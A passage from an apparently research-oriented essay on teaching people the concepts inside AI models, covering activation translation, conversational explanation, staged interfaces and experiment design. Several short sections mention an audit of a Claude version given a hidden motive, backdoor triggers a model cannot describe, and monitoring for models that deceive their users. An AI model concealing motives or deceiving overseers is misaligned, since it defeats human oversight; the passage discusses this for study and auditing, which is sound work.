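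The best evidence that the translations are useful again comes from models. Anthropic had AI agents investigate a version of Claude with a deliberately hidden motive. Agents that could read the translations found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, and agents with other tools found it in fewer than 3%. Neither group could see the data that had created the motive. The experiment did not include human investigators.

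### Where ordinary words might run out

Researchers can score a translation only if they know what it should contain, so they test the method on things people have words for, such as a user's occupation or the rhyme that a model is about to write. These tests can't show how the method would handle a concept that no existing word fits. It might produce a long but accurate description, or it might produce the nearest familiar word, which would hide the difference.

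A model may be unable to describe some of its own activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The model might be unable to put the trigger into words even though other tools can detect it. They call this concern speculative, but a later Anthropic paper gives it some support, judging by the one-line summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The summary describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on and a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath them.

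Other translation tools are more limited. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers as tokens, the words and word parts in the model's vocabulary. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. But it can return only existing tokens, so it cannot mark a concept as new.

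Anthropic has nevertheless translated model activations into text to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team used to seek a full account of how neural networks work, and now favours research that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that directly inspect a model's internal activity are more urgently needed. But Anthropic says that translating every activation would take too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because the method writes hundreds of tokens for each one.

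A monitor has a different purpose from a teacher. It can be useful if it detects a familiar warning sign, such as an intention to deceive, that a person can then investigate. We can't infer from its success whether ordinary language could teach someone the idea behind one of AlphaZero's moves.

Hewitt's and Anthropic's approaches could be combined. A translation might bring a learner close to a concept, and a new name would remind the learner that the familiar words don't quite fit. Researchers could test whether the name helps by giving two groups the same description and examples, and giving only one group the new name. Both groups would then predict how the model classifies new cases.

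### Explanations that adapt to the user

Kim and colleagues want language models to adapt their explanations to each user in conversation, whereas a new word or a translation is the same for every reader. They call this approach agentic interpretability. The model keeps track of what the user knows and offers help without waiting for the user to ask the right question. Over several exchanges, the user should get better at understanding and predicting the model.

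The paper's main example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles at the right difficulty and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters in the real study could not ask why another move was worse.

In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde proposed two methods for teaching new concepts to people who interpret models. In pre-explanation learning, people study the concepts before they get the explanation that uses them. This resembles the experiment in which people learned to merge rows of fruit before they learned to sort them. In mechanistic Socratic explanation, people learn the concepts through questions and answers during the explanation. This method is closer to agentic interpretability, and suits a learner when nobody can predict which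 concepts they lack. Both methods still need trials with human learners.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing what users have learned by asking them to predict what the model will do. If the concept is the model's idea of a good answer, users would see new answers and predict which ones the model will rate highly. The test needs a baseline, because if the model approves of 80 answers in 100, a user who always predicts approval will be right 80% of the time without having learned anything.

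Conversation makes such experiments harder to control, because each user's replies change the lesson. Kim and colleagues propose that developers use language models in place of students in early tests, which would be quick and cheap. But as with the teachability filter in the chess study, a model's progress may be a poor guide to what a person will find difficult.

Supporters of the approach acknowledge its limits. A conversation may miss important parts of a model's behaviour, so it is a poor way to get a complete explanation. It also depends on a cooperative model, so for high-stakes safety work, where a model might deceive its users, Kim and colleagues recommend inspecting the network directly.

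They still think conversation could be useful in such cases. Researchers could change a model's internal activity while it explains what it is doing, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence it doesn't control. This is an idea for future research, and a model could pass the test and still be deceptive.

Even an honest model may give a poor explanation. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who use grammar fluently but often can't state the rules. They hope a user's questions will help both the user and the model work out what the model is doing.

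### Can language models teach at the right level?

Agentic interpretability assumes that a model can judge what its user knows. The Russian answers show how that judgment can fail. The model's internal activity contained a detailed but unfounded picture of the user as a Russian speaker, which shaped its reply. The mistake was obvious to the user because the reply was in the wrong language. If a model overestimated someone's knowledge of chess, the error would be harder to notice, since the user might blame the difficulty of the subject.

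School mathematics offers some evidence that a model can teach well with supervision. In 2025, Google and the learning platform Eedi reported a randomised trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who needed help chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor read each message LearnLM drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts with at most two characters changed.

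When the pupils moved on to the next topic, those who had worked with LearnLM solved about 66% of new problems, compared with 61% for those who had worked only with human tutors. This tests transfer, because the problems went beyond the topic of the tutoring. But the trial was exploratory, and with 165 pupils a difference of this size could partly be due to chance. It also doesn't show that LearnLM judged each pupil's level correctly, since good general questions might have helped pupils at any level.

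The machine-made explanations had mixed effects in the Island Game and no clear effect in the sorting experiment. Tutoring with LearnLM worked better, perhaps because pupils could say what confused them, while learners in the other two studies couldn't ask about the explanations. However, the studies also differ in subject, age group and length of teaching, and LearnLM's pupils were learning mathematics that people had taught for generations.

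The human tutors could correct LearnLM because they knew the mathematics. If a model tries to teach a concept that no person understands, nobody can check its messages in that way. The learner may accept a clear and convincing explanation that is wrong, and would discover the error only by using the explanation to predict what the model does next.

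## How a staged interface for model concepts could work

A staged interface is software that adjusts to the learner, as a tutor can, by showing a simplified or familiar subset first and adding unfamiliar parts as the user masters them. Designers have tried this with ordinary programs since the 1980s, so there is some evidence on what users gain from a simple first stage and what happens when they move on from it.

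### Software with training wheels

Beginners often get into trouble with a program by choosing functions they don't need. *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* (Carroll and Carrithers, 1984) describes a commercial word processor with such functions disabled. In two experiments, people learned more efficiently with this "training wheels" version.

In *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration* (1987), Catrambone and Carroll then moved learners to the full program. Those who had started with training wheels were better at its advanced functions than those who had trained on the full program. *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2007) reports that the two groups did equally well on a task similar to the one they had already practised.

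Starting with fewer functions can help people learn basic tasks, although changing stages can also have drawbacks. *Multi-Layered Interfaces to Improve Older Adults' Initial Learnability of Mobile Applications* (Leung, Findlater and colleagues, 2010) reports a study in which 32 people, half of them aged 65 or over, learned to use a phone's address book. One group started with five functions and later moved to all 24, while the other had all 24 from the start. On their first attempt at the basic tasks, the older people with five functions made 47 unnecessary button presses, compared with 138 for those with 24. They also finished in about half the time.

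When the first group moved to the full version, they got worse at the tasks they had already learned, though they learned new tasks just as well as the other group. The full menus listed related functions together, so familiar functions had moved to new places. Leung and colleagues think keeping familiar functions in the same place would have made the change easier. An interface for model concepts could add new concepts without rearranging the old ones.

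A simple first stage can also leave people less aware of what the full version offers. Findlater and McGrenere gave 30 people who had never made a PowerPoint presentation a short task and then a longer one. Ten started with only the 44 most basic commands, and ten used the full set of 260 throughout. The first group found the commands they needed more quickly. But after both groups had done the longer task in the full version, the first group recognised an average of 3.1 out of 20 advanced commands they had not used, while the second group recognised 7.1.

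The remaining ten people started with a version that showed the advanced commands but marked them as unavailable. They recognised an average of 6.2 commands, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups, and nine of them preferred the full version. Greying out concepts that a user has yet to learn may therefore be unpopular.

Few studies have varied how quickly the stages change. *Double-fading support* (2000) describes 30-hour courses in computer-aided design in which students started with detailed guidance and most functions locked. Among 88 students learning software with deep menus, those whose guidance faded slowly did better than those whose guidance faded faster or not at all. The approach worked less well for 120 students using a program that kept most functions visible as icons. The right pace therefore seems to depend on the software as well as the learner.

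*Investigating the Impact of Training on Transfer*, a meta-analysis of training methods, found small to moderate benefits from training wheels, from scaffolding and from training that adapts to the learner, but no benefit from giving learners control. The multi-layer interfaces described in *Promoting Universal Usability with Multi-Layer Interface Design* (Shneiderman, 2003) give learners control, because users move up when they need more features or have time to learn them. For model concepts, a test may be a better guide to when someone is ready to move up, because people can't easily tell what they have failed to notice.

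A simplified description of a model can be wrong, which is an important limit on the comparison with ordinary software. A simplified menu is incomplete but not wrong, because "Delete contact" does the same thing in a menu of five functions as in a menu of 24.

### A loop for teaching model concepts

The design proposed below combines methods that researchers have tried separately, but none of the studies described so far tested the whole sequence.

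1. Estimate what the user knows by asking them to predict how the model will treat a range of cases.
2. Choose a concept that is close to what they know and will help them learn later ones.
3. Teach it under a familiar label with typical examples, then add exceptions.
4. Test the user on new cases without showing the explanation.
5. If the user passes, retire the familiar label and give the concept its own name.
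6. Update the estimate and choose the next concept. If the user failed, choose an easier one that leads towards the same target.

Suppose a model rates answers to questions, and one of its concepts is close to what people call a confident tone. The interface could first label the concept "confident" and show answers that score high and low on it. It would then show answers that sound confident but score low. Once the user could predict these scores too, the interface would replace "confident" with a new word.

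An interface that selects concepts by how easy they are to understand could leave out the unfamiliar ones it is meant to teach. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training a text classifier to use concepts that are easy to understand. A language model describes each concept from examples, and another uses the description to mark the relevant words in new texts. A concept is rated more comprehensible when these marks are closer to the words the classifier relied on. If the language model finds no meaning in a concept, training pushes the classifier to stop using it. This is reasonable for building a classifier that people can follow, but hiding such concepts when explaining an existing model would make the explanation less complete without changing the model's behaviour.

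The third step resembles a method that Bo and colleagues (2024) tested with users in *Incremental XAI*. The method starts with general factors for typical cases, then adds a few changes for special ones. In one example, the explanation uses a factor of $63,000 per thousand square feet for small houses and $240,000 for houses over 2,500 square feet. Users remembered these explanations better than separate explanations of individual cases. The factors were familiar ones such as floor area, so the studies support teaching the general case before the exceptions but don't show whether this would work for a concept without a name.

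The compression theory suggests adding the exceptions before users get too used to the simple rule.

### Why the order of concepts changes the distance

An invented example shows how an interface could choose an order. Suppose that a network describes each answer with four numbers, and let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be the directions that correspond to each number alone. The user already understands e₁ (confident wording) and e₂ (length) but has no words for e₃ and e₄. The interface has two concepts to teach:

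A = (3, 0, 1, 0) / √10

B = (1, 1, 3, 1) / √12

Dividing by √10 and √12 gives both vectors a length of 1, so the squares of each vector's four weights add up to 1. We can then measure the distance to a concept v as the share of its squared length outside the directions the user knows:

d(K, v) = 1 − ‖P_K v‖²

Here K is the set of known directions and P_K v is the part of v that lies within them. The table shows the results before and after the user learns e₃.

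| Concept | Distance if the user knows e₁ and e₂ | Distance if the user also knows e₃ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/10 = 10% | 0% |
| B | (9 + 1)/12 = 83% | 1/12 = 8% |

If the interface teaches B first, the user faces a step of 83%. If it teaches A first, and the user learns the direction e₃ from it, the steps are 10% and 8%. The second step is small because e₃ makes up most of B.

A mathematician could recover e₃ from A by subtraction, since e₃ = √10 A − 3e₁, but a person who studies examples of A has no reason to do this. They may conclude that A is just confident wording, because e₁ accounts for 90% of its squared length.

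This mistake would rarely change the user's answers. Suppose a concept counts as present when its score is above zero, and the four numbers vary independently and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The angle between A and e₁ is 18.4 degrees, so their scores have opposite signs in 18.4/180, or about 10%, of cases. A user who ignores e₃ would therefore get about 90% of a random test right. The interface would record e₃ as known and offer B as a step of 8%, although it is still a step of 83% for this user.

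Pairs of examples with equally confident wording but different scores could prevent this. For example, A scores 0.95 on (1, 0, 0, 0) and −0.32 on (1, 0, −4, 0), so a user who has to explain the difference must look beyond the wording. The interface could also add a stage in which e₃ is more prominent, such as C = (1, 0, 1, 0) / √2, where it makes up half of the squared length.

A more basic weakness is that the measure, like the novelty filter for AlphaZero's concepts, captures distance in the network rather than in a person's mind. It puts a lesson on e₃ alone at 100%, farther away than either A or B, even though people might find a single unmixed pattern easiest to learn. An interface could use the measure for a first guess at the order, but would have to correct the guess with users' test results.

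### Testing what users have learned

The 90% score shows why an interface needs test cases where the familiar label and the machine concept disagree. If half the cases are like this, a user who relies only on the label gets about 50% right. The cases must also be new to the user.

Predicting where a concept appears doesn't require knowing what it does. To test this, researchers can intervene on the model by adding a multiple of the concept vector to its internal activity:

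new activity = old activity + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Before seeing the result, the user predicts how the model's output will change. Some trials should instead add a random vector of the same length, to catch users who expect every intervention to have the same effect. The change has to be moderate, because a very large α could put the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

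Learners should take both tests at the end of the lesson and again some weeks later, with no label or explanation on the screen. Leung and colleagues found that people who had learned on the simple address book still did better after 30 minutes, but this is weak evidence of what they would have remembered a month later.

### Moving from one explained model to another

A user who has learned how one model works may apply the same ideas to another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, studied this with pairs of related models, such as one for diabetes risk and one for heart disease risk. The explanation for each model is a simpler linear formula that multiplies the patient's value for each factor by a weight and adds up the results.

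The researchers explained the second model by describing how its weights differ from the first model's. The weights in the table are invented, but the changes come from the study.

| Factor | Weight for diabetes | Change | Weight for heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.3 | About the same | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.5 | 1.6 times bigger | 0.8 |
| Average blood sugar | 5.1 | 5.1 times smaller, in the opposite direction | −1.0 |

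The method favours explanations in which most weights stay the same, so users have fewer changes to remember.

In interviews, students who received no explanation of the second model tended to reuse the weights from the first. For blood sugar, this interference would reverse the effect. In the main experiment, 400 people predicted results for both models and then tried to recall the weights. Some saw the changes, while others saw a separate explanation of the second model, only the explanation of the first, or no explanation for the second. Overall, those who saw the changes predicted the second model's results best and best understood how the two models were related.

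A harder version, with 222 people, used models with different factors, such as height and weight in place of body mass index. Users had to work with a grid of numbers that linked the two sets of factors. For the health models, they did no better at predicting the second model or recalling the weights of its factors than people who saw a separate explanation. Showing how two explanations are related can therefore help, but not if the relation is as hard to learn as a new explanation.

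These results offer limited support for a staged interface. The factors all had familiar names, and the tests came in the same session of about 70 minutes. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their method works for generative AI. The study's main measure of understanding compared people's predictions with the results of the linear explanation rather than the neural network it explains. Someone could do well on this measure and still be wrong about the network wherever the explanation is wrong.

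### When the simple version is wrong

An early stage of the interface would have the same problem. If it teaches the pricing of small houses as a general rule, users will greatly underestimate the value of extra space in a large one. They may also not realize that anything is missing, like the people who started with 44 PowerPoint commands. People who lack a command will eventually want to do something and find that they can't, but an explanation that lacks a concept still gives an answer, and the user may believe it.

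The interface could reduce this danger by showing how often each stage's explanation matches the model. For example, it could display that the current explanation correctly predicts the model's rating in 80% of cases, along with some examples where it fails. It could also withhold explanations for cases that depend mainly on concepts the user has not reached. A warning alone may not be enough, because people can know that an explanation is incomplete without knowing where it fails.

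### When a familiar label hides a difference

A familiar label makes the first lesson easier, but it can hide how the concept differs from the everyday idea, as with the "sentiment neuron". People's experience with concepts they named themselves suggests that this is a real problem.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studied models that first rate a set of named concepts and then base their answer on those ratings. For a photograph of skin, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale", and the answer is whether the condition is malignant. Users could correct a rating with a slider and see whether the answer changed.

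Twelve dermatology doctors and trainees used such a model on ten images each. Their corrections often made the concept ratings more accurate but generally did not improve the model's diagnoses. The model evidently did not use the concepts as the doctors expected, even though dermatologists had chosen the concept names.

Furby and colleagues conclude that sliders can also lead people to trust a model too much. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, and about half of them had sliders. When people used the sliders, their moves matched the model's advice 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% when they didn't, but their moves did not become significantly better.

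The evidence for this is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 86.7% counts matches with the model's advice from either before or after a user moved the sliders, so these users had more chances to match. They agreed with its original advice only 76.7% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Some may have adjusted the sliders until the model recommended the move they already wanted. That would still be a danger, because they could mistake the new answer for independent support.

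Doctors, by contrast, agreed with the model's original diagnosis less often when they used the sliders (65.6% of the time) than when they didn't (81.8%). The model diagnosed about 70% of the images correctly. The researchers think that using the sliders helped doctors judge how far to trust the model, but doctors may instead have used the sliders when they already doubted it. Future studies could separate these explanations by recording each person's answer before showing them the model's.

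Replacing the familiar label with a new name would remind users that the concept is different, but they would again face the difficulty of leaving a temporary notation. An interface could ease the change by showing both names for a while and marking the cases where only one applies. Users could then see why the new name is needed, whereas children learning Hedy did not always see the purpose of its quotation marks.

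### Comparing large steps, small steps and translation

An experiment could test whether the stages are worth the trouble. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups and give everyone 90 minutes to learn concept B from the earlier example.

| Group | First 30 minutes | Next 30 minutes | Last 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | B | B | B |
| Several small steps | A | C | B |
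| Unrelated concepts first | Unrelated concept | Another unrelated concept | B |
| Plain translation | Description of B in ordinary English | Same description | Same description |

The translation group would see the same examples of B as the large-step group, but with a description instead of a new name. Researchers could write the description or use a method that translates a model's activity into text. All four groups would end with the same short set of mixed examples, so no group would have practised B more recently than another.

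The unrelated concepts control for the effect of general practice, as the random positions did in the AlphaZero study. If A and C lead towards B, the small-step group should do better than both the large-step group and the group that started with unrelated concepts. If the large-step group does best, the time spent on A and C would have been better spent on B.

Everyone would then predict the model's behaviour on new cases and after interventions, and repeat both tests four weeks later. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups:

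n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 10, they need 16 × (20/10)² = 64 people per group. If a quarter of the participants don't return after four weeks, the researchers must recruit about 86 per group, or 344 in all. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several real concepts at different distances, because one concept could be unusually easy.

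Such experiments are expensive, so researchers might first try their lessons on language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested whether 14 models would rank different kinds of explanation in the same order as people had in five earlier studies. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

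In one of the five studies, which was about teaching, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. They scored 63.6% after explanations of what would have changed each result, 61.4% after explanations of causes and 59.0% with neither. The models did a similar task with invented data, so that prior knowledge could not help them. Eight of the 14 models ranked the three kinds of lesson in the same order as people did, and the average correlation was 0.71. With only three kinds of lesson, a random ranking would match people's one time in six.

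A model's scores can be much higher or lower than people's and still rank two lessons correctly, if they are off by a similar amount on both. The two best lessons were 2.2 points apart. A model that scored 20 points above people on the causal lesson and 19 above on the other would keep them in the same order, but the order would reverse if it scored only 17 above on the other. Models are therefore most useful for comparing lessons with very different effects, and the effects of small and large steps may not differ that much.

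Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to supplement tests with people. Particular caution is needed with machine concepts, because models may share concepts that confuse people, as with "lack". A model can also reread every example in its prompt when it answers a question, so testing it can't show what a person would still remember after four weeks.
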